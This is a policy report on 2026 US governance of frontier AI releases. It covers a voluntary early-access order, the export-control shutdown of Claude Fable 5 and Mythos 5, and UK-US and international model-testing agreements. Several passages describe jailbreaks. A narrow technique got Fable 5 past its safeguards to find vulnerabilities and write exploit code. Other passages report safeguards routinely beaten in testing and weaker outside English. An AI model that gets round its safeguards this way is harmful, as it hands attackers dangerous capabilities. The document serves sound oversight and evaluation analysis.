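The administration says companies are free to make their own decisions about releases. After the reports of a green light for GPT-5.6, a White House official told Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of a release "rest entirely with the companies." The official pointed to the order's licensing clause and described all testing and meetings as voluntary. The order's text supports this account, since Section 3 contains no penalty and a company that launched a model without asking anyone would not break the order.

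Critics focus on the order's practical effects. Constantin (2026), in *The White House says its AI framework is done*, argues that a classified threshold combined with a 30-day preview works as a gate in practice. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, accepts that the order is voluntary but warns that the review windows and partner lists could become something companies feel they must comply with. Protect Democracy makes the strongest claim, arguing that the executive branch is now choosing which companies can release products and which customers can have them, without legislation authorizing it to do so.

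A second dispute in July concerned the partner lists for Anthropic's and OpenAI's early-access programmes, Project Glasswing and Daybreak. The White House had announced Gold Eagle, a clearinghouse where government and industry coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. CNBC then reported that the two companies would need Washington's approval before adding partners. *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the White House again called participation voluntary. Quartz (2026), summarising the same CNBC report, described Gold Eagle as the body that would approve new partners.

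If CNBC's sources are right, officials are using a power that neither Section 2 nor Section 3 of the order gives them. K&L Gates' *GOLD EAGLE Takes Flight* (2026) explains that Gold Eagle comes from Section 2, which covers finding and fixing vulnerabilities, and is separate from the framework for frontier models. Section 3 lets the government help choose partners, but only in collaboration with a developer that has volunteered.

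The best evidence of pressure is OpenAI's behaviour. It limited a major release in a way that it publicly opposed, when it could lose customers by delaying. It had also just seen how export controls affected Anthropic's models, so it would have understood the risk of refusing without being threatened. OpenAI may instead have acted voluntarily, since it had been cooperating before those controls and may have valued the extra testing. But if it could have refused without consequences, it would probably have negotiated for more than 20 customers.

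The scheme is legally voluntary, but the largest developers would find it hard to refuse in practice. No company is known to have refused a request. According to Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* (2026), the lack of clear rules also means that companies have to deal with personalities and politics as well as policy. A formal licensing system would at least have published criteria and a way to appeal. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, already calls the present arrangement "de facto" licensing.

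### Room for a foreign testing institute

Section 3 provides for access by the federal government and trusted partners. It neither offers nor prohibits access for foreign governments' testing bodies, such as AISI, which leaves them two ways to get a model before release.

The developer and US officials could select the institute as a trusted partner. The order doesn't define that term or restrict it to Americans. But early access is meant to promote secure innovation and protect critical infrastructure, and testing a model's safety for another country fits that purpose only loosely. The institute would also have to wait until the US government's turn was over. For GPT-5.6, a partner admitted on the first day had only nine weekdays before the general release.

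Alternatively, the developer could invite the institute under a separate contract, before or during the US government's testing. The order does not forbid this, but US officials might treat it as a release to a trusted partner. They would then expect to see the model first and to help decide who else could see it. The nondisclosure terms might also be an obstacle. In the order, they protect the developer's secrets while the government has the model, but the unpublished framework could impose duties on the developer too.

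In August it was unclear whether any foreign government could qualify as a trusted partner. The European Union declined to comment and the UK did not respond, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Ten weeks later, Conner still listed as an open question whether the framework prevents developers from sharing models with other governments. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, treats the order's early preview as exclusive to the US government and puts "voluntary" in quotation marks.

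That reading goes beyond the text, but it may describe what companies do in practice. A company that has just let the US government approve its customers one by one is unlikely to give a foreign government an unreleased model without asking Washington first. The question took on practical importance in September, when new models were withheld from AISI.

### Proposals for a firmer system

Some proposals would keep the order but fix its flaws. In October the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objected that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so nobody outside the agency can catch its errors. It proposed that the Defense Department bring in federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory and Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute, as third-party assessors. These centres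 have secure facilities and technical staff with security clearances, and they don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. NIST would publish criteria for trusted partners, based on what an organisation does.

Publishing the criteria would take almost no effort and would answer the complaint about favouritism. It would also let a foreign institute find out whether it could apply. Using the research centres is a less complete answer. They are independent of the developers, but the Defense Department funds several of them and the NSA is part of that department, so those centres would be checking their own sponsor's work. The extra step would also use up part of a 30-day window.

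Other proposals would make voluntary testing mandatory. In June Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that the order should go further and require tests for cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). Until then, safety advocates, including Anthropic, had mostly asked for measures such as transparency laws and export controls on chips. Amodei wrote that these were not enough, and that Mythos Preview had made the risks undeniable.

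Anthropic's accompanying plan, *Policy on the AI Exponential*, would let the government "block or deter" the deployment of models that pose a significant risk of catastrophe. Anthropic also asks governments and industry to fund independent evaluators, give them access and set standards for them. According to Quartz (2026), the rules would apply to models trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations if the developer earns over $500 million a year from AI or spends over $1 billion on AI research and development.

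In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November 2026, Amodei proposes rules that would apply earlier in development. Frontier companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and host evaluators in their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. Blocking training rather than deployment addresses a weakness of the June order, under which a company can use a new model internally for months before the government's window opens.

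The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a different proposal, in which CAISI would have to evaluate each model before release but could not block it. If CAISI missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. The institute criticizes this requirement because it would bind companies only as far as CAISI had the staff and tools to keep up. It adds that with only about five frontier companies, government assessors might be faster and more independent than a private assessment industry built from scratch. On its present budget, CAISI would struggle to evaluate every major release.

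Sacks, whose concerns had reportedly stopped the May draft, called the November plan "regulatory capture", Axios reported in December. The term means that an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself, usually by making compliance too expensive for newcomers. The suspicion is reasonable when a leading company proposes the rules for its own market. Anthropic already employs large safety teams and could pay for evaluators and audits more easily than a rival that is still catching up. A mandatory wait between models could also help whichever company is ahead when the wait begins.

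The thresholds in Anthropic's June plan weaken the charge of regulatory capture, because they would exempt small companies and cover Anthropic. The existing framework is also more open to capture than a statute would be. A few large companies edited it in private, and their competitors can't read the result. Congress would have to debate a bill in public, so smaller developers could criticize the thresholds before they became law. The White House Accord of September 2026, which added outside auditors, is voluntary too, so a company can still refuse a government test without breaking any federal testing law.

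## The June 2026 export control order on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before giving any foreign national access to Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't tell which of its users were foreign, so it switched both models off for everyone. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, by the law professor Rozenshtein (2026), calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model. The order also applied to foreign nationals who test models for safety, including those on Anthropic's own staff, though most of the public argument was about customers.

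### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models on 9 June. According to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, AISI and several private organisations had joined Anthropic's teams in the preceding weeks to attack Fable 5's safeguards, for thousands of hours in total. Anthropic expected that somebody would eventually find a universal jailbreak.

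Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a narrower way past the safeguards. They used it to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to the administration.

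The two sides disagree about what happened next. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Another official said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic said the government had given it only verbal evidence of a possible jailbreak.

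Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. It required a licence to export the models to any country, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, according to *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026) by Spencer Fane, a law firm that represented an Anthropic customer in a lawsuit over the order.

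Americans could still legally use both models. But Anthropic had no reliable way to check a user's nationality in real time, and a single mistake could have been a crime. Its older models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

### From shutdown to return

On Sunday 14 June, more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter asking the administration to lift the restrictions, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that on the same day a senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem. Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce Department officials on Monday.

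Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House of Representatives wrote to Lutnick on 18 June with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). They asked when officials had first raised their concerns, whether officials had asked Anthropic to pause voluntarily, whether other companies' models had the same capability, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted.

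Lutnick partly lifted the order on 26 June. A second letter allowed Anthropic to provide Mythos 5 to its own foreign employees and to the organisations on an attached list, including their foreign employees. The letter removed the need for a licence rather than granting one. Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", and Fable 5 remained under the original controls, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic described the recipients as US organisations that operate and defend critical infrastructure.

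On 30 June, 18 days after imposing the controls, Lutnick withdrew them for both models. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day. Mythos 5 came back more slowly because, although a licence was no longer needed, Anthropic was still coordinating with the government about restoring it to other members of Project Glasswing, including foreign ones.

### What changed in between

The main technical change was a new classifier for Fable 5, trained to detect the behaviour in Amazon's report. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), it blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless requests more often during ordinary coding. The 99% figure covers only that technique, so it is weak evidence of how well Fable 5 would withstand a new one.

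CAISI tested the safeguards from before and after the change. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers agreed that both versions were "extraordinarily strong". The public can't check this against a CAISI report, because CAISI had paused its reports on model reviews that month. If the old safeguards were that strong, the Commerce Department forced a model off the market despite its own testing body's high opinion of the model's protections, which is awkward for the government. Officials may have believed that even very good safeguards weren't enough for a model this capable, but they haven't said so.

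Anthropic also checked whether Amazon's examples revealed an unusual danger. It found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code. This is good evidence that the examples themselves gave attackers nothing new. But a skilled attacker might still have been able to use the technique for something worse, and Anthropic had a large commercial interest in the answer. Independent evaluators could have helped settle the question, but the shutdown had cut off their ordinary access too.

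Anthropic also promised the government that it would look for and fix security risks, work with officials on standards for current and future releases, and report malicious activity, according to Spencer Fane. In its own announcement, Anthropic promised to give designated government partners expanded early access to powerful new models and their safeguards, send technical staff to work with government evaluators, and provide computing power for their tests. The order therefore improved the US government's access to future models, but these commitments included no equivalent access for foreign institutes or independent evaluators.

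### The law behind the letter

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department control exports of civilian technology with possible military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) applies the act through the Export Administration Regulations. Many items need a licence because they appear on a published control list. BIS can also require a licence without changing that list, by sending one company a private "is-informed" letter saying that it needs a licence for particular transactions.

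Such letters take effect immediately, without public consultation. The Commerce Department has used them fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the letters do not need formal approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. S&P Global (2026) reported that the Anthropic letter had no interagency review.

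Lutnick cited two legal powers, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's analysis, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). Section 4817 of Title 50 of the US Code, part of the 2018 act, allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the regulations, which concerns foreign military intelligence, lets BIS require a licence when there is an "unacceptable risk" that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia, Belarus and Venezuela.

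BIS's *§ 744.22 Restrictions on exports, reexports, and transfers (in-country)* also provides that officials review licence applications with a "presumption of denial", meaning that refusal is the default. Anthropic could apply through an online government portal, but it had little reason to expect a quick licence for each foreign user.

The order applied to people inside the United States through the deemed export rule. Under this rule, giving controlled technology to a foreign national in the country counts as an export to that person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. For example, if a company lets a Canadian engineer on a temporary work visa open a controlled file in San Francisco, that counts as an export to Canada.

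US citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons under this rule, according to BIS's *Deemed exports*. A French citizen with a US green card could therefore have used Fable 5 legally, while a French colleague on a temporary visa could not. The University of Pittsburgh's *Deemed Exports* also lists foreign governments, their agencies and international organisations as foreign persons.

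### Whether using a model is an export

Customers use Fable 5 by sending prompts and receiving answers, while the weights stay on the server. According to Mayer Brown, Lutnick's letter nevertheless treated this access as a release of the model. The second letter supports that reading because it exempted the foreign employees of organisations that would use Mythos 5 without holding its weights. They would have needed no exemption if remote use had not counted as an export.

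The government did not publish its reasoning, but lawyers have suggested two arguments it could make. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers distillation, in which someone sends a model a huge number of questions and uses the answers to train another model. A foreign company could copy some of Fable 5's abilities this way without obtaining its weights. Anthropic has accused the Chinese company Alibaba of trying to extract Claude's capabilities this way through almost 29 million exchanges, according to Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*.

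The other argument is that some of the model's answers might be controlled technology. The regulations define "technology" to include information needed to develop, produce or use another item, so detailed instructions for building a controlled cyberweapon might qualify, even when a chatbot writes them. Rozenshtein thinks this argument could arguably cover some outputs. But it supports a ban on particular answers much better than a ban on every foreign user, most of whom want help with something harmless.

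Lawyers raised several objections to treating access as an export:

- BIS has long taken the opposite position on cloud software. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, it found that remote use is not an export if the user receives no underlying technology or source code. The opinions were still on its website when Mayer Brown wrote.
- In January 2026 the House passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would let BIS control remote access to restricted technology. Lawmakers would hardly need that bill if BIS already had the power.
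- BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The rule on deemed exports also excludes object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, although a skilled engineer can sometimes reconstruct source code from it. Harvard Law Review compares this with distillation, which also takes laborious work to extract something the user never received.
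- Section 744.22 names particular countries, but the letter covered every foreign person in the world. It is hard to see how a British hospital's use of Fable 5 creates a risk of diversion to Russian military intelligence.

Section 4817 directs federal agencies to identify emerging technologies together, in a process that includes a public comment period. The Commerce Department may then control those technologies, and the U.S. Code lists "informing a person" that a licence is required as one way to do so. That wording supports the use of a letter, but only if the agencies had properly identified the technology first. The four House members asked whether the agencies had done this.

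These objections make the order look vulnerable, especially as it applies to ordinary customers. The government's position is stronger when someone has direct access to the model's weights. Rozenshtein calls the weights the cleanest fit for export controls, and giving a foreign engineer access to them looks much more like a traditional transfer of technology.

No court decided the issue. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued the government on 23 June, arguing that the order exceeded the department's powers. The company dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026). The government could therefore interpret the law the same way in a new order, and a developer would have to comply while a court considered the challenge, unless a judge suspended that order.

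### What the order meant for four kinds of tester

Lawyers' analyses of the letter mention no exemption for safety testing. This mattered less during the shutdown because Anthropic had removed ordinary access for everybody. It would matter more under a longer order, or if a developer could reliably separate American users from foreign ones.

AISI had tested Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Because AISI is a foreign government agency, it counts as a foreign person, and Anthropic would have needed a licence to let it continue after 12 June. This follows from the wording of the letter and the definition of a foreign person. Neither AISI nor Anthropic has described an application. AISI's good relations with Washington would not have removed the requirement, and a request on its behalf would have faced the presumption of denial.

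The 26 June letter probably didn't help foreign institutes either, because Anthropic described the approved recipients as US organisations. A foreign institute can still test older models and work on results it already has. But it can't check whether a reported flaw in a restricted model is serious or whether a repair works, which is when an independent second opinion would be most useful.

An organisation incorporated in the United States is not itself a foreign person, so an order like this one would let it keep testing with its American staff, but its employees on temporary visas would have to stop. If a non-profit had 30 researchers and eight were on such visas, the other 22 could continue. But if its only biologist were among the eight, it could no longer run its biology tests.

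It would also have to watch for indirect access. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised companies to check whether foreign employees or contractors could reach the models through internal tools and automated systems. Evaluators often run tests through such systems. It is less clear whether a foreign colleague could read the transcripts. If the government controls only the model, sharing a transcript may be allowed, but if it regards some outputs as controlled technology, sharing them could also be an export. A cautious evaluator would probably separate its staff by immigration status, which would slow the work and make it harder for colleagues to check one another's results.

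The second letter covered the foreign employees of approved organisations, so an evaluator on the list could have kept its whole staff. But the list was for organisations that run or defend critical infrastructure, and most independent evaluators do neither.

The public record shows that the order affected the developer's own foreign safety researchers, because Anthropic reported that it expressly included the company's foreign employees. Some of these researchers may also have had direct access to the model weights, and the government's legal case is strongest for that kind of access. Rozenshtein warned that such a control could exclude some of the people needed to fix the problem that worried the government.

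The 26 June letter let Anthropic's foreign employees use Mythos 5 again but left the controls on Fable 5 in place for another four days. Read literally, the letters let a foreign researcher work with Mythos 5, the less protected version, but not with Fable 5, whose safeguards Anthropic was repairing. Anthropic has not said whether this delayed the repair. Officials may have dealt with Mythos 5 first because network defenders needed it most.

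CAISI, a US government agency, tested the old and new safeguards, so the controls did not prevent the government from evaluating the model. The legal reason is probably that people with US security clearances are almost always citizens, and giving citizens access inside the country is not an export. The regulation also leaves open an exception for certain exports by or to US government agencies, which could allow access for staff abroad. An agency that used foreign contractors or visiting researchers would still have to prevent them from accessing the model.

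Reddie lists government agencies among those that regained Mythos 5 on 26 June, so agencies had lost some ordinary access in the shutdown. But an agency testing the model for the government was still far better placed than any other outside tester. CAISI's own department had imposed the controls. Its researchers may still have judged the safeguards entirely on their merits, but no tester outside the government was well placed to confirm the result.

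### The argument over a power to block models

Officials emphasized different reasons for the order in public. Lutnick's letter relied on the risk that the models would reach foreign military intelligence. Sacks focused on the jailbreak, which he said enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon", and accused Anthropic of putting its consumer product ahead of safety. In July Kessler declined to confirm that Jassy had contacted the White House. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he told the committee, attributing the decision to the government's own evaluation of the risks. When members asked who had done the analysis, he pointed to CAISI. His answer is hard to reconcile with Transformer's report that CAISI's evaluations had little influence on the outcome.

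The government's concern was reasonable in principle. Only the safeguards kept the public from using Fable 5's full capabilities, and officials who learned of a flaw in them could not know how much more an attacker might unlock by building on it. An attack could have happened while they waited to be certain.

But the jailbreak of Fable 5 does not explain why the order also covered Mythos 5. The vetted partners using Mythos 5 already had it without the cyber safeguards, so a way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards gave them nothing new. The risk that Mythos 5 would be diverted abroad might justify controls on it, but the government published no evidence that any partner was likely to pass it on.

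Some observers suspected that the administration was punishing Anthropic, which was already in a separate legal dispute with the Pentagon. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable cyber skills. Less than two weeks after the order, the administration asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6, which weakens this suspicion because Anthropic was not the only target. Still, OpenAI received a request before launch, while Anthropic received a legal order after hundreds of millions of people had gained access.

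In its statement on 12 June, Anthropic supported giving the government power to block unsafe deployments through a "statutory process that is transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". It argued that the order met none of these conditions, and that no company could release a new model if every narrow jailbreak led to a recall. The second argument is persuasive up to a point, because no developer can yet make a model completely resistant to jailbreaks. Officials therefore need a way to tell minor failures from dangerous ones.

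Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft and Google began drafting such a test after the dispute. Their proposal would score a jailbreak on how much it adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it makes possible, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on at least the first two. Because the companies would be writing the scale for their own products, a government would need evaluators who could check their scores. The Washington think tank CNAS (2026) proposed that the government create a central process to receive reports of jailbreaks, assess their severity and choose a proportionate response.

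The argument against waiting for a full statutory process is that a serious flaw may need action within hours. Congress could allow for that by permitting a short emergency suspension, followed by written reasons and a prompt technical review. The June order used emergency power but provided for no such review, and Lutnick's withdrawal letter did not add one. The letter lets the Commerce Department restore the licence requirement if circumstances change or Anthropic breaks its commitments but, as Spencer Fane points out, it includes no criteria, hearing or appeal.

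The episode also gave companies a new reason to volunteer, since BIS might act if they did not. Ten days before Lutnick's letter, Executive Order 14409 had ruled out mandatory licensing under its framework for early access. When a member of Congress asked in July how the government could get the next developer to come forward, Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not follow the executive order's path.

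## Agreements between governments to test models together

Two governments can agree to share testing methods, lend each other staff and pass on what they find, but a testing institute cannot use such an agreement to get a new model that the developer has withheld from it. The model belongs to the company, so each institute needs the company's consent. After June 2026, it may also need a US export licence.

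### The UK-US memorandum

The UK and the United States signed a memorandum of understanding on AI safety on 1 April 2024, five months after each announced its own AI safety institute. The UK government's *Collaboration on the safety of AI* (2024) sets out the main elements, all of which are phrased as intentions.

The most important part of these agreements is a shared approach to evaluating models, including methods, infrastructure and procedures. If two institutes build a test the same way, one can use the other's result without repeating the work.

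The institutes also planned at least one joint test of a "publicly accessible model". Anyone can use such a model, so the governments could run this test without asking a company for anything. The summary includes no similar plan for unreleased models.

The two governments intended to do technical research together and to "explore" exchanges of staff. They would share information across all their activities, but only in accordance with national laws "and contracts". The condition about contracts gives developers a good deal of control. If a company's contract forbids AISI to pass on results, the memorandum does not override it, and the American institute does not receive them. The governments also intended to make similar arrangements with other countries and to work on international standards for safety testing.

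The promise to share information was soon useful. In June 2024 AISI tested a near-final version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and gave its results to the US institute, according to the company's model card, as quoted in the forum post *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*. The US institute did not sign its own agreement with Anthropic until August. It therefore received findings about a model it had no agreement to test, which is about as much as a deal between governments can provide.

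But the reliability of a partner's results depends on how much access the partner had to the model. The same post infers that AISI had very shallow access, because Anthropic would have mentioned anything deeper. This is a guess, but if it is right, AISI could have missed dangerous abilities, and the Americans would have had no way to check.

### Where such agreements stop

The Australian Government has published the full text of a similar agreement, the *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada* (2026). Its areas of cooperation are exchanging information on evaluations, joint research, common standards and staff exchanges.

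- The memorandum creates no legally binding rights or obligations. The two departments must settle disputes by talking, and either can leave with six months' notice.
- It does not authorise them to share classified information. If one institute found that a model gave real help with a nuclear weapon, and its government classified the finding, it would need another channel to warn the other.
- Each side pays its own costs. An institute that lacks computing power or staff gets neither from the agreement.
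- Each side is expected to keep the other's material confidential and to give reasonable notice before disclosing it.
- Questions of intellectual property need separate contracts, such as non-disclosure or licensing agreements.

No developer is a party to the memorandum, so the two departments could not have promised each other access to a model.

### The joint evaluations of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1

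In late 2024 the British and American institutes jointly tested an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release. Anthropic released the upgraded Sonnet on 22 October, and OpenAI released o1 on 5 December. The companies provided the access. In their technical report on Sonnet, US AISI and UK AISI (2024) planned further tests after release only "as enabled by their agreements with leading AI companies".

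"Joint" meant that each institute ran its own tests and the two compared methods and interpretations. The table gives some of the results, with the best comparison model's score in brackets.

| Area | US institute | UK institute |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber | 40 public hacking challenges. Sonnet 32.5% (35%), o1 45% (35%) | 47 challenges, 32 of them private. At "apprentice" level, Sonnet 36% (29%), o1 46% (46%) |
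| Biology | Public multiple-choice research questions. Both models roughly level with the comparison models, and better when given software tools | Results not published |
| Software and AI development | Improving a machine-learning model. Sonnet 57% (48%), o1 48% (49%) | Private software engineering tasks. Sonnet 66% (64%), o1 50% (67%) |
| Safeguards (Sonnet only) | Public jailbreaks succeeded in most cases | Public and private jailbreaks routinely succeeded |

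This division of labour let each institute check the other's results. A model may have seen public challenges during its training, so AISI's private ones were a useful addition. Sonnet scored slightly below its best rival on the American cyber tests and slightly above on the British ones. Neither gap means much, since a difference of 2.5 percentage points on 40 challenges is one challenge.

One of the published figures for o1 is also uncertain, because two accounts of the same work disagree. The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) gives o1 a score of 46% on the British apprentice-level tasks, equal to its best rival. NIST's summary, *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*, gives it 36%, ten points behind.

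The institutes had access for a "limited period", according to NIST's summaries, which don't give the number of days. In that time, staff first ran the tests on a practice set of tasks and reviewed the results by hand, looking for faults that might have lowered the model's performance. They then adjusted the prompts and test environments before running the full tests.

The early version of o1 that the institutes received often made mistakes when calling software tools or formatting its answers, so staff added simple ways for it to recover from errors and ran the full set of tests again. It also lacked some of the protections that OpenAI planned for the public version. The institutes may have left safeguards out of the o1 evaluation because testing unfinished protections would have revealed little about the finished product.

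US AISI and UK AISI warned readers not to treat the results of their Sonnet tests as a sign that the model was safe or appropriate to release. The tests covered only a few narrow areas. The institutes also spent far less on each task than it would cost to pay a person to do it, and they expected the public to find better techniques, including better ways around the safeguards. The scores are therefore best read as a minimum, since a determined user could get more out of the model.

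Both companies received the initial findings before release. The public had to wait until about four weeks after Sonnet's release and two weeks after o1's. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet* and the o1 summary mention no change that either company made in response, so it is hard to tell whether the tests affected the releases.

### UK-US cooperation since then

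The two institutes kept working together in 2025. They again had separate contracts for their work on Anthropic's misuse classifiers. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* refers to the company's "respective agreements" with them.

In September 2025 the governments signed another memorandum, the Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, nuclear energy and quantum computing. One clause in the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding Between the Government of the United States of America* and the United Kingdom gives CAISI and AISI a shared mission "to promote secure AI innovation", partly through better measurement and standards. CADE's *UK and USA sign technology prosperity deal* also lists model evaluation and staff exchanges. According to the White House's *President Trump Signs Technology Prosperity Deal with United Kingdom* (2025),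 the deal "strengthens and refocuses" the partnership.

"Refocuses" is probably the more accurate verb, because the 2024 memorandum covered only safety, while the 2025 deal puts the institutes' work alongside plans to export American and British chips, data centres and models. Trade disputes can now delay the package. *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (Kirkwood, 2026) reports that talks on the deal restarted in February 2026 but that it was still only partly revived in October. The governments had not settled their differences over Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules, neither of which concerns model testing.

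In July 2026, CAISI and AISI published their joint evaluation of an open-weight Chinese model. The Trump administration, however, asked US developers not to share unreleased models with AISI, and had reportedly dropped the request by 11 October, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). The administration made the request despite two memoranda between the US and the UK.

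A newer defence partnership between the UK and the US is unlikely to fill the gap, because it covers military technology rather than the safety of companies' unreleased models. Business Quarter's *UK-US AI partnership targets critical infrastructure* (2026) describes an arrangement between the two countries' defence ministries to develop AI and autonomous systems that work together.

### Britain's agreements with Australia and Canada

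Britain signed a memorandum with Australia on 25 May 2026. Under it, AISI and the Australian AI Safety Institute aim to share information about new capabilities and risks, compare testing methods, do joint research and support the international network of institutes. The UK government's *UK and Australia agree deeper ties to tackle AI risks* presents the memorandum partly as a response to the rapid growth of AI's hacking skills. The memorandum also prepares for staff exchanges, according to Government Technology's *UK & Australia agree MoU on AI security risks*.

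Australia was still setting up its institute when it signed the memorandum, according to the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026). Britain will therefore probably provide most of the expertise at first. Staff exchanges may be the most valuable part for the Australians, because much of the skill in testing is noticing that a model failed for a silly reason, and people learn that through practice. The overview includes no commitment to provide access to models.

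UK AISI's *Fourth progress report* announced a partnership with Canada in 2024, and the two governments renewed it on 13 October 2026. The Cabinet Office's *UK-Canada renewed AI security partnership* (2026) says they will explore "coordinated evaluations". This could mean tests like those of Sonnet and o1, for which a developer would have to give Canada access as well, or dividing up work on open-weight models, which the institutes could start without a developer's permission.

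### The international network and its three exercises

The widest arrangement is the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, which first met in San Francisco in November 2024. Its ten members are from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the United States. In late 2025 it changed its name to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The members have published three joint exercises, all meant more to improve testing methods than to judge particular models.

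In the first joint exercise, in October and November 2024, the American, British and Singaporean institutes ran the same three public tests on Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta. They knew the tests were probably too easy to show anything new, but they wanted to see whether three teams would get the same results. At first the results differed. On school mathematics problems, Singapore measured a score of 89.9%, while the other two measured around 95% or 96%. The teams compared code and found that they had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and extracted its answers differently. Singapore's corrected score was 96.2%.

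On a reading test, the model scored 82.7 when American testers ran it and 73.3 when British testers did. *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models*, by the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, attributes the gap to the Americans having worked harder on the instructions and had the model reason before answering. A government that receives only a partner's score can't tell whether it reflects the model or the tester, which is the best practical argument for agreements on testing methods.

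The second exercise, in February 2025, had one part on languages and another on cybersecurity. For the language part, Singapore tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts about crime, privacy, intellectual property and jailbreaks. Native speakers at the other institutes checked the answers. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) found that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English. In several languages, including Kiswahili and Telugu, a model might warn the user and then give part of the harmful instructions anyway.

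In their third exercise, published in July 2025, the members moved on to testing agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The United States did not take part. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, with about 1,500 tasks in nine languages. The testers also had two other AI models grade the results. According to UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise*, those graders disagreed with human reviewers about 23% and 28% of the time, usually because they were too lenient. An institute that relied on them would tend to overstate how safe agents are.

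AISI led the other half, on hacking, and ran the tests with Australia and the European Commission's AI Office. The Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise of the International Network* (2025) describes the Office's part. The three partners varied settings such as the number of attempts and the amount of text a model could process before it had to stop. Doubling the text limit produced almost no extra successes. Seah, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *International Joint Testing Exercise*, attribute this partly to the models' behaviour. One model repeatedly restated the same plan in 55% of its attempts, while the other tended to give up early. Faults in the test computers affected 13% to 40% of the tasks that the models failed, so the scores may be too low.

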